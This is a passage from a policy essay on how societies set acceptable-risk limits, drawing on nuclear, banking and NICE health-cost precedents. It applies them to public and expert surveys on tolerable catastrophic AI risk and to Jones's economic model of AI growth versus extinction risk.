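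The two objectives were nevertheless still in place when the NRC published its history almost 40 years later. They may have lasted partly because they have little binding force. The NRC uses them to judge whether its rules are strict enough, but they do not replace those rules or determine on their own whether a plant gets a license. After the trial period, the final policy omitted the more contentious numbers, which were a limit on the frequency of core melts and a figure for how much to spend on reducing radiation exposure.

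### What changed in 2024 and 2025

Congress returned to the subject in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which the Senate passed by 88 votes to 2. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include regulating efficiently and not unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. It did not change the "adequate protection" standard.

President Trump went further in an executive order of May 2025. He accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks with too little regard for the cost, and told it to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. The order gave the NRC 18 months to decide on each application to build and operate a new reactor, and 18 months to finish revising its regulations. The following month Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause.

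The order also directed the NRC to reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. Like the benzene dispute, this is a question of inductive risk. If the NRC assumed that small doses were harmless, the estimated number of cancers from an accident would fall without any change to the reactor. More designs could then meet the 0.1 percent objective in the safety goals, although nobody had voted to accept more risk.

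The written goal has changed much less than the policy around it. The lopsided Senate vote suggests that politicians of both parties wanted to make it easier to build reactors. It is weaker evidence that they agreed on how much danger to accept in return, because they could vote for the act without choosing a level.

### Britain's tolerable risks

British regulators set their limits after a public inquiry. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, on the east coast of England, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992.

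HSE distinguished a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that it is under proper control, and expect further efforts to reduce it. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. A regulator can therefore allow an activity without claiming that the public is content with it.

HSE drew its numbers largely from everyday life, as in Starr's method. In the most dangerous jobs in industries such as mining, about 1 worker in 1,000 died each year. HSE took this as roughly the most risk any worker should face and set the limit for the public at a tenth of that, 1 in 10,000, which was close to the average risk of dying on the roads. At the low end of the scale, gas fires and explosions at home killed about 1 person in a million each year, and few people worried about them.

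British nuclear regulation still uses these figures. According to Koessler and colleagues, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A person who lived for 50 years at the upper limit would have about a 1-in-200 chance of dying because of the plant, compared with 1 in 20,000 at the lower limit.

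Fischhoff's objection applies here too. Drivers accept the danger of the roads because they want to get somewhere, but a family living beside a reactor may benefit no more from it than a family 200 miles away. HSE recognized that people demand much lower risk when someone else imposes it, and wrote that the final judgment was not for "experts alone". The public was invited to comment, but only 24 organizations and individuals had responded by July 1988, according to the energy secretary's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1988). HSE's parent commission concluded that the proposed risk levels should be tolerable, provided strict regulation continued.

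Public scrutiny had some effect. After another inquiry into a planned reactor, at Hinkley Point, HSE adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations. But Parliament never enacted any of these numbers. The law they rest on requires only that employers reduce risks "so far as reasonably practicable".

### How far countries differ

Regulators also set limits on accidents that kill many people at once. They usually write such a limit as a formula that gives the highest yearly likelihood they will allow for an accident that kills at least *N* people. The table applies several formulas from the Federal Railroad Administration's review to accidents that kill 1,000 people or more.

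| Place and activity | Highest yearly likelihood allowed | For 1,000 deaths or more |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, transport of dangerous goods | 0.1/*N* | 1 in 10,000 |
| Hong Kong, hazardous installations | 0.001/*N* | 1 in a million |
| American fire-safety standard, gas plants | 0.001/*N* | 1 in a million |
| Belgium, hazardous installations | 0.01/*N*² | 1 in 100 million |
| Netherlands, hazardous installations | 0.001/*N*² | 1 in a billion |
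| Switzerland, hazardous installations and road tunnels | 0.001/*N*² | 1 in a billion |

Some regulators also set a lower limit, below which they consider the risk acceptable and require no further reduction. Koessler and colleagues, citing the same review, report that this limit ranges from 1 in a million a year in Britain to 1 in 100 billion in Switzerland. However, the review's formula gives 1 in 10 million for Britain, which makes the Swiss limit 10,000 times as strict rather than 100,000 times.

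The limits differ less than they appear to, because they cover different things. The British limit applies to a whole community near a port, road or railway, while the Swiss limit applies to a single installation or 100 meters of road tunnel. A 10-kilometer Swiss tunnel has 100 such sections. If each had a 1-in-a-billion chance of a disaster killing 1,000 people, the chance for the whole tunnel would be 1 in 10 million, which is still one-thousandth of the upper British limit in the table.

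The formulas also reflect different values. An accident that kills 1,000 people must be 10 times as rare as one that kills 100 under a limit that divides by *N*, and 100 times as rare under a limit that divides by *N*². The *N*² limit makes sense to people who think a single disaster is worse than many small accidents with the same total number of deaths. Hong Kong and Belgium go further and prohibit installations that could kill more than 1,000 people in one accident. A total ban is hard to apply because nobody can prove that the chance of an accident is zero.

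Differences this large between rich countries are hard to explain by the science, which is available to all of them. The Swiss public may be more averse to disasters than the British public, but the review gives no evidence of this, and the regulators may just have made different choices. This is a problem for proposals to apply such limits to AI, because the limit could differ by a factor of thousands depending on which country is copied.

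### How safe banks should be

The main safety rule in banking sets a minimum level of capital, the funding that comes from a bank's shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers lose anything. More capital makes failures rarer but may make loans more expensive. Tucker thinks elected politicians should decide, or at least approve, how resilient the system must be.

No legislature seems to have stated how often it would accept a banking crisis. Most of the numbers in banking rules come from the Basel Committee, an international group of central bankers and supervisors. Its formula for loans is meant to give a bank enough capital to cover its losses in all but 1 year in 1,000. The committee said in 2005 that it chose this demanding level partly to allow for errors in banks' own estimates, so the figure was never purely a judgment about how much risk society should accept.

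After the 2008 crisis, the committee raised the minimum for the strongest form of capital from 2 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets to 4.5 percent, and added a buffer of 2.5 percent. This time it published a cost-benefit analysis, in which it estimated that countries had suffered a banking crisis every 20 to 25 years on average, and that each extra percentage point of capital would reduce economic output by about 0.09 percent. The public had just lived through a crisis and plainly wanted fewer, but nobody had asked people how much output they would give up to achieve that.

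Legislators have written some of the resulting numbers into law. The European Union's 2013 capital regulation contains both the 4.5 percent minimum and the 1-in-1,000 formula. The European Parliament and national governments approved it, which partly meets Tucker's demand. But they were mostly adopting a standard that supervisors had already negotiated, and members could vote for 4.5 percent without saying how many crises that would allow. In 2018 Congress told American regulators to set a simple capital ratio for small banks between 8 and 10 percent, which also limits the officials' choice without stating an acceptable risk.

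Insurance offers a better precedent because it shows that legislators can vote on a probability. Solvency II, a European directive of 2009, requires each insurer to hold enough capital to have a 99.5 percent chance of meeting its obligations over the coming year. Legislators thus approved a 1 in 200 risk of failure. However, the standard covers each company separately. If 200 insurers were all exactly at the limit, an average of one a year would fail, and a shock that hit them all could bring down many at once. A standard for the whole financial system would have to address that possibility.

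Britain has left the level of acceptable risk in banking to officials. Parliament told the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee to protect the resilience of the financial system without taking steps likely to significantly harm the financial sector's contribution to long-term growth. In December 2025 the committee lowered its benchmark for the capital that the banking system needs from about 14 percent of risk-weighted assets to about 13 percent. American officials have changed their minds more quickly. In 2023 they proposed raising large banks' capital requirements by 16 percent overall. In 2024, after intense opposition from banks, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision said he would seek a 9 percent increase for the biggest banks.

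### The price of a year of health

Health agencies have had to put a price on benefits as well as a limit on harms. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) evaluates new treatments for the National Health Service (NHS). In England, the NHS must normally fund a treatment within three months of NICE recommending it. NICE measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, so a drug that gives a patient four more years at half of full health provides two QALYs. If the drug costs £64,000 more than the existing treatment, the NHS would pay £32,000 for each QALY.

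NICE had no explicit threshold when the government created it in 1999. According to a UK government impact assessment, NICE formally adopted a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY in 2004. The range reflected patterns in its committees' earlier decisions, and officials regarded it as a practical compromise between what the NHS could afford and what patients could get. This is a version of Starr's method, except that NICE inferred the acceptable price from its own committees' past choices rather than the public's.

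The public does have a say in another part of the calculation. For its latest update, NICE (2025) had 1,200 members of the public judge how good or bad different states of health are. Their answers help determine how many QALYs a treatment provides, but not how much the NHS should pay for each one.

The price the NHS pays for a quality-adjusted life year (QALY) from a new drug also affects patients who will never take the drug, because the NHS budget is limited and the money can't also be spent on their care. In 2015 the economist Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated that the NHS could gain a QALY from other treatments for about £13,000. The estimate is uncertain, but if it is right, other patients lose more than two QALYs for each one the NHS buys with a new drug at £30,000.

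The range stayed the same for more than 20 years. Prices in Britain rose by more than 70 percent between 2004 and 2025, so the threshold became stricter in real terms without anyone deciding that it should. Governments and NICE also made exceptions. From 2011 the government paid for some cancer drugs through a separate fund, including drugs that NICE had turned down. For very rare diseases, NICE can use a threshold of £100,000 to £300,000.

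In December 2025 the government raised the standard range to £25,000–£35,000. The change was part of a trade deal with the United States, which agreed in return to spare British medicines from tariffs (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*). The drug in the example above, at £32,000 per QALY, is above the old range but within the new one. NICE expected to recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines each year, in addition to the 70 or so it already recommended.

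Ministers announced the new range before they had the legal power to impose it (government answer in Parallel Parliament, *Prescription Drugs*, 2026). They held a five-week consultation on giving themselves that power, then changed the regulations in March 2026. NICE began using the new range in April (NICE, 2026).

*Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), from the Department of Health and Social Care, summarises 203 consultation responses. Of the respondents, 76 percent opposed ending NICE's duty to consult when ministers order a new threshold. A smaller majority, 57 percent, disagreed with limiting the ministers' power to the standard threshold, but for conflicting reasons. Many wanted ministers to have no such power, while some businesses wanted them to control more of NICE's methods. The respondents chose to take part, so these figures are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. The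 government went ahead with its proposals unchanged, reasoning that the threshold is "a matter of public policy" and therefore a decision for elected politicians. NICE keeps control of its other methods and still evaluates each medicine.

This division of labor is close to what Tucker recommends, since elected politicians now choose the level and experts apply it. NICE's chief executive, Samantha Roberts, supported it, saying in Building Better Healthcare's *NICE hikes cost-effectiveness threshold for new NHS drugs* (2025) that it was right for the government to decide how much a tax-funded service spends on health. But how ministers used their new role also illustrates the case for insulating the decision from politics. They raised the threshold as part of a trade bargain, a change that drug companies favored, and patients who lose other care as a result will probably never know it.

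### When agreement came

In all three fields, officials chose an acceptable level of risk before the public had agreed on one. Banking came closest to prior agreement, because hardly anyone wants banks to collapse. But the public has never settled how much growth or lending to give up for safer banks, and capital requirements keep changing.

The British nuclear limits have the best claim to have won agreement after they were set. They passed through two public inquiries, other industries adopted them, and no large campaign has tried to overturn them. But most people have probably never heard of them, so the agreement is mainly among regulators, industries and the few citizens who took part. The limits are also easy to accept because they are so far apart. People who disagree about whether a risk of 1 in 50,000 is too high can still support a system that judges such risks case by case, based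 on cost.

The American nuclear goals are two years older and also still in place, but the recent effort to change how the NRC weighs safety against other benefits suggests that the dispute never ended. NICE's threshold lasted for two decades because governments tolerated it and paid for exceptions when it became politically difficult. Elected politicians have now taken responsibility for the threshold, which gives it more democratic authority than it had in 2004. It is still unknown whether the public agrees with it, because the government consulted on who should set the threshold and not on what it should be.

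## What surveys show about acceptable catastrophic AI risk

Nuclear, banking and health officials set limits on risk before the public had agreed on any. Governments that want to limit catastrophic AI risk have little survey evidence of what limit the public would accept. Pollsters have questioned people about AI many times since 2023, but very few of the questions were about how much danger people would accept. Most were about how dangerous people think AI is, or whether they want governments to regulate it.

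A risk estimate is easy to confuse with a risk tolerance. The estimate is how likely someone thinks a harm is, and the tolerance is the highest likelihood that person finds acceptable. The following example uses three invented voters and their views on the chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century.

| Voter | Risk estimate | Highest risk the voter would accept | Wants to slow AI down |
|---|---|---|---|
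| Ana | 20 percent | 10 percent | Yes |
| Ben | 2 percent | 0.1 percent | Yes |
| Carla | 2 percent | 5 percent | No |

A pollster who asked only about slowing AI would put Ana and Ben in the same group. But if new safeguards cut the risk by three quarters, and all three voters believed it, Ana's estimate would fall to 5 percent, which she can accept, while Ben's would fall to 0.5 percent, still five times his limit. A regulator told to slow AI until it was safe enough would then have to side with one of them, and the original poll would not help it choose.

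### Support for regulation across parties and countries

Americans of both parties want more regulation of AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 percent said too much. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found similar majorities among 1,007 likely voters in June. The percentages in the table's first row come from the Annenberg survey, and the rest come from the AI Policy Institute's.

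| View | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 68 | 80 | 58 |
| Mandatory safety standards are better than no regulation | 78 | 82 | 77 |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 86 | 88 | 83 |

The last two rows probably overstate support, because people who answer surveys tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements. The institute also recruited its respondents from online panels that anyone can join. These problems less easily explain the small gap between the parties, which is consistent with other evidence. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI is not a polarized issue, although the parties differ in how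 much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

Age divides Americans on AI more than party does. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73 percent of voters over 65 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. Half of the younger group preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, compared with 65 percent of all voters, though 74 percent of the younger group still wanted the off switch.

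Polls from the fall of 2026 also found public support for limits on AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found a smaller lead for regulation, with 41 percent of Americans expecting federal rules not to go far enough, 27 percent expecting them to go too far, and many of the rest unsure. In all 50 states, more people worried about too little regulation than about too much.

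Australians are at least as keen on regulation. According to Melbourne Business School, 77 percent think it is necessary, and only 30 percent think current laws and safeguards are adequate. The European evidence is more about general attitudes to AI than about policy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) drew on surveys of about 2,000 people in each of Britain, France, Germany, Poland and the United States. Only 31 percent were confident that AI would benefit humanity. But respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, which suggests that many had not given it much thought.

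AI had become a more prominent issue by the American midterm elections in November 2026. A few days before the vote, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Democrats then won both houses of Congress. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by the news site Transformer (2026), judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups favoring AI safety had done well and the industry's groups badly, and that strong legislation had become much more likely.

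The elections are modest evidence that voters want more regulation, but almost no evidence of their views on catastrophic risk. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), described candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. Someone who votes against a data center because of the electricity bill has not expressed a view on how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

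### What people would give up for safety

The AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between policies, including a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, support for the ban fell to 21 percent, and 66 percent chose the standards.

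Many people who prefer a ban to no regulation like mandatory standards even more, which is reasonable because standards are the middle option. The standards in the survey required companies to guard against extreme risks such as AI-made biological weapons, but did not specify how far companies had to reduce those risks. A voter who would accept a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe and a voter who would accept only 1 in a million could therefore both choose them. Similarly, people who agree that a company must show it can control its AI may disagree about how much evidence is enough.

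Support also shrinks when safety has a stated drawback. Public First polled Americans for Politico in September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds estimated the risk to be at least moderate. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the Russian state news agency, also gave the poll's results on trade-offs. Forty-eight percent wanted to pause work on more advanced AI, and 31 percent wanted it to continue for its benefits. When asked to choose, 43 percent would accept the United States falling behind other countries in exchange for safer AI, and 37 percent would rather take the risk to keep the lead.

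The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but a 43 to 37 split shows far less agreement than the 86 percent who want an off switch. Similarly, nearly everyone opposed inflation until they had to choose between lower inflation and lower unemployment.

### An Australian survey of acceptable risk

The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), carried out in Australia in 2025, went further and gave people probabilities to accept or reject. The psychologist Michael Noetel presented the results in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026). Among the 933 Australians who took part:

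- 94 percent expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80 percent would support a 10-year delay in advanced AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Even 50-year delays had majority support.
- Half would refuse a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

The aviation result looks like agreement on a level of risk, since airlines' safety record is well known. Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year worldwide. He compares this with expert forecasts of AI catastrophe, the lowest of which is 2 percent by 2100, and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times as risky.

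The size of that gap depends heavily on the unit. If we assume for simplicity that a catastrophe would kill everyone, a 2 percent chance of one is 600,000 times the risk of dying on a single flight. But someone who takes 10 flights a year for 75 years has about a 1-in-40,000 chance of dying in a crash, and 2 percent is only 800 times that. Noetel's multiple of 4,000 lies between these figures. Multiplying 150 deaths a year by 4,000 gives an average of about 600,000 deaths a year from AI, which matches his comparison to five full airliners crashing every day.

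On any of these measures, the experts' estimates are far above the aviation standard, so Noetel's main conclusion holds. But a legislature that wanted to write the standard into law would need to know whether people meant the risk of one flight or of a lifetime of flying, which differ by a factor of 750. Most respondents probably meant neither. "As safe as flying" is a common way of saying "very safe", and some people may have been thinking of everyday faults in AI products rather than catastrophe.

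The question about a delay is more informative because it includes a trade-off. Eighty percent thought a 10-year wait was worth it to cut the risk from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. This does not show that they would accept a 0.5 percent risk, since someone who finds any risk above 1 in a million intolerable would also prefer 0.5 percent to 5 percent. As Noetel reports it, the question also did not spell out what people might lose by waiting, such as new medical treatments. In a discussion of *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, a researcher from an earlier round of SARA was unsure whether the answers would have changed if the trade-offs had been more prominent.

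### What the even split means

The third question comes closest to measuring tolerance, because it names both a risk and the benefits of taking it. About half of respondents refused a 1 percent risk in exchange for a stable climate and 20 more years of life, so the median respondent's limit for that trade is roughly 1 percent. With 933 respondents, random sampling error alone could move the share who refused by about three percentage points either way.

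About half the Australian public would find a limit of 1 percent too dangerous even with those benefits. A vote would be closest to a tie at that level, so a legislature could not treat 1 percent as the public's settled preference.

A single question also cannot show the highest risk each person would accept. Some of the people who refused might accept 0.9 percent, while others might accept no risk at all. Those who did not refuse might have a limit of 1 percent or 10 percent. Researchers could find out by randomly dividing a larger sample into groups and asking each group about a different risk, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 5 percent. Despite the even split, there would be a fair amount of agreement if nearly everyone's limit were between 0.5 and 2 percent, but not if the limits ranged from zero to 10 percent.

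The answers to the questions are also hard to combine into one standard. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44 percent of respondents expected aviation-grade safety but did not refuse a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. These views may be consistent, since people could want AI to be as safe as flying in general but accept more risk for an extraordinary benefit. But an agency could not use "as safe as flying" as a fixed limit if so many of the people who favor it would make such a large exception.

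SARA does suggest that most Australians would probably oppose a 1 percent risk limit for an ordinary new AI model. The benefits in the third question were far larger than anything such a model is likely to offer, and people who refuse a 1 percent risk for those benefits would presumably refuse it for less. The finding that 80 percent would wait 10 years also suggests wide agreement that 5 percent is too high, at least if waiting would reduce the risk.

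The public agrees on a range, which could be enough for delegation if the range were narrow. But "well below 5 percent" includes both 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion, which differ by a factor of 10 million, while the upper and lower British limits for nuclear risk differ by a factor of 100. The public's preference is far too vague to pass the test of specificity, and responses to the third question suggest that it also fails the test of breadth once someone proposes a number near 1 percent.

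### How firmly people hold their views

The best evidence on stability comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which interviewed the same 1,241 Americans twice in 2026, about four months apart. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI barely changed, from 65 to 68 percent, but opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent. So people's general view of regulation can stay stable while their opinion of a specific project changes quickly.

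Annenberg also measured the correlation between people's first and second answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation was 0.64 for the effect people expected AI to have on the country and 0.55 for data centers. For comparison, it was 0.66 for how often people had used AI in the past month, a factual question whose true answer can change. The answers were more stable than the random ones Converse called non-attitudes, but many people changed theirs.

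Australians' views on the pace of AI have also been steady. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found that almost two-thirds thought AI was moving too fast, about the same share as six months earlier. So the direction of public opinion is reasonably stable, at least over months.

People's risk estimates are much less firm. In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction and gave them a list of verbal answers. About 66 percent chose "not at all likely". In June it asked for a percentage chance by 2100 instead. The median answer was 15 percent, the average was 26 percent, and the most common answer was about 1 percent. If opinion had not changed in between, at least 16 percent of the public would have to regard a chance of extinction of 15 percent or higher as "not at all likely". More probably,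 many people had no definite estimate and the format of the question influenced their answers.

Estimates of the risk have also risen as AI has spread. *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (Roy Morgan, 2025) reports that 25 percent of Australians saw a risk of human extinction from AI within 20 years, up from 20 percent in 2023. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* summarizes four American surveys that used open questions to measure how many people thought of the danger unprompted. The share rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 24 percent in the latest survey, although the article calls the method rough.

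A single event can change some people's estimates of the risk from AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

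Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent. Respondents chose from seven broad ranges, and this was a move of only one range. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people did not change their answer. Newcomers to the arguments moved most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about them before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

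These people had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they were far from typical, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The study also had no comparison group that heard the opposite case. It still suggests that a good speaker can, within an hour, shift the views of people who are new to the subject, as most of the public is.

Kestin and Soares did not ask how much risk people would accept. Someone whose estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent may have tolerated 1 percent both before and after the talk. To learn whether tolerance is stable, researchers would have to offer the same people the same trade-offs months later, in different words. SARA's results alone cannot settle this. Its questions concern choices almost nobody has faced, so many respondents may have formed their preferences while answering.

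Another sign that people have not thought much about catastrophe comes from a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about existential risk were the least effective at mobilizing support in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. The researchers attribute the weaker response to existential risk partly to people's reluctance to think about death. Whatever the cause, this response makes it harder for public debate to produce a considered view of the acceptable risk.

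### How far experts agree

Expert estimates of the danger vary too widely to anchor public opinion. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares used for comparison, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent for the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the average to 16.2 percent. Noetel reports forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 of 2 to 12 percent from people with good records in forecasting tournaments, and 2 to 25 percent from AI researchers and company leaders. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if nothing changed, but the definition of catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence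 at 10%* (2026) put the question from the 2023 survey to 241 language models, and the more expensive models tended to give higher answers.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that such probability estimates mislead because they hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In 2024 they asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most. Only 3 percent named existential risk, while 11 percent named malicious use. The other 97 percent may still have thought extinction possible, since someone can put its probability at 5 percent and worry more about fraud or propaganda. In the same survey, 87 percent of researchers thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks, compared with 57 percent of the British public in a 2023 survey. Experts who see larger benefits might well accept more risk than the public would,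 so a legislature should be wary of substituting their tolerance for the public's.

Even if all experts agreed on one estimate of the risk, they would still have to say what level is acceptable and why. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts clearly wanted a limit above which risk is unacceptable, with an average rating of 1.25, but they showed much less support for any particular way of justifying one.

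| Basis for a risk threshold | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Surveys of the risk that experts consider acceptable | 0.63 |
| Existing limits in other industries | 0.61 |
| Cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| The risks people seem to accept in everyday activities | −0.02 |

A rating of 0.6 is a little over halfway from neutral to "somewhat agree". The first three methods are practically tied but could produce very different limits. Schuett and colleagues concluded that there was no consensus on how to justify specific thresholds. Like the public, then, experts agree that a limit should exist but have no shared way of choosing it.

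Everyday preferences drew the least support of the four, but this does not show that the experts opposed consulting the public. The statement about everyday preferences described Starr's method, which has well-known flaws. The questionnaire included a statement about a threshold based on a survey of experts, but none about a threshold based on what members of the public say they would accept.

In a separate, more relevant question, the experts gave an average rating of 0.66 to setting thresholds with input from the public. That is mild support, but it was the lowest rating for any of the six groups in the question, behind academic institutions at 1.43 and AI companies at 1.12. Some participants worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a good reason not to ask the public how likely an AI-assisted pandemic is, but a weaker reason not to ask how large a chance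 of one they would accept, because technical training does not qualify anyone to answer that for others.

### Citizens' panels

A poll records what people think when contacted. A citizens' panel might be a better way to find out whether a considered view of acceptable risk exists, because its randomly chosen members have time to hear from experts and argue with one another first.

The best-known panels on AI were not asked to choose an acceptable probability of catastrophe. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. Participants tended to accept humanlike chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to a chatbot. In 2024 the Belgian government convened 60 randomly selected people to discuss what the European Union should do about AI.

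*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI policy largely lacks a level of risk that society has accepted, which lets developers call their systems safe without meeting any agreed standard. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for structured public deliberation on how often AI systems may fail in uses such as emergency response and medical triage. Its proposed model is the process that set aviation's one-in-a-billion standard for failures. But the paper describes that process as a consensus among experts, so it is a poor precedent for finding out what the public would accept.

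A panel on catastrophic risk would need to see each limit's benefits and likely drawbacks and, given how the Harvard audience's views shifted, hear from speakers who disagree. Members could then vote for their preferred limit on risk and, separately, for every limit they could accept. The second vote matters more for delegation. People who start on opposite sides of 1 percent may never agree on the best number, but nearly all of them might accept some limit, perhaps 1 in 10,000, and not campaign to change it.

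## Why people with different values accept different levels of AI risk

Suppose the members of a citizens' panel agreed on every fact about AI, including how likely a catastrophe is, how much richer AI could make people, and how much safer it would be after ten more years of research. Their preferred limits on the risk could still differ by a factor of hundreds, because they might disagree about how much extra income matters compared with staying alive, whether people not yet born count, and whether anyone may take this risk on behalf of others. More research would not settle these questions, but economists and philosophers have shown how much each one affects the level of risk a person would accept.

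### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones considered an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. He asked how much of that risk a society should take to maximize its expected welfare.

To compare income with survival, Jones started from a standard American estimate that preventing one death is worth about $10 million. A 40-year-old has roughly 40 years left, so each year of life is worth about $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 of goods and services a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. Jones calls this ratio *v*.

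In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate, but each year of using it brings a 1 percent chance of extinction, a loss worth *v* times consumption. Society can stop whenever it likes and keep what it has gained. Continuing is worthwhile until *v* reaches 10, when the expected loss from another year equals the 10 percent gain. The value of *v* starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

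How fast it rises depends on curvature, the economists' term for how quickly extra income loses value as a person gets richer. With a curvature of 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of income is worth the same, so going from $80,000 to $160,000 improves a life as much as going from $40,000 to $80,000. With a curvature of 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, and with a curvature of 3, a quarter as much.

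How long society should use the AI depends heavily on the curvature. In the logarithmic case, society should use it for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer and carry a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should never start, whatever the curvature. Jones wrote that he made up both yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off.

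In his second model, society takes a single risk when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live to 100 on average. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking, in percent.

| Curvature | AI brings 10 percent growth | AI brings infinite wealth at once | AI brings 10 percent growth and doubles life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35 | 93 | 57 |
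| 2 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 29 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 27 |

With a curvature of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth raises the limit very little, because there is a ceiling on how good money can make a life. Longer lives raise it a great deal, because they add more of what extinction would take away. Growiec and Prettner (2025) reached a similar conclusion about wealth in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their model, a planner acting for humanity might give up advanced AI altogether if the risk of extinction could not fall to zero. This result changes only if the model assumes that consumption can improve lives without limit.

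### A simplified example

A stripped-down version makes the role of values easier to see. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Let a year of life today be worth *v* = 6, and let AI add *g* to the value of every year. Going ahead with a one-off extinction risk of *p* gives an expected value of (1 − *p*)(*v* + *g*) per year, and giving up AI forever gives *v*. Going ahead is better as long as

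*p* < *g* / (*v* + *g*)

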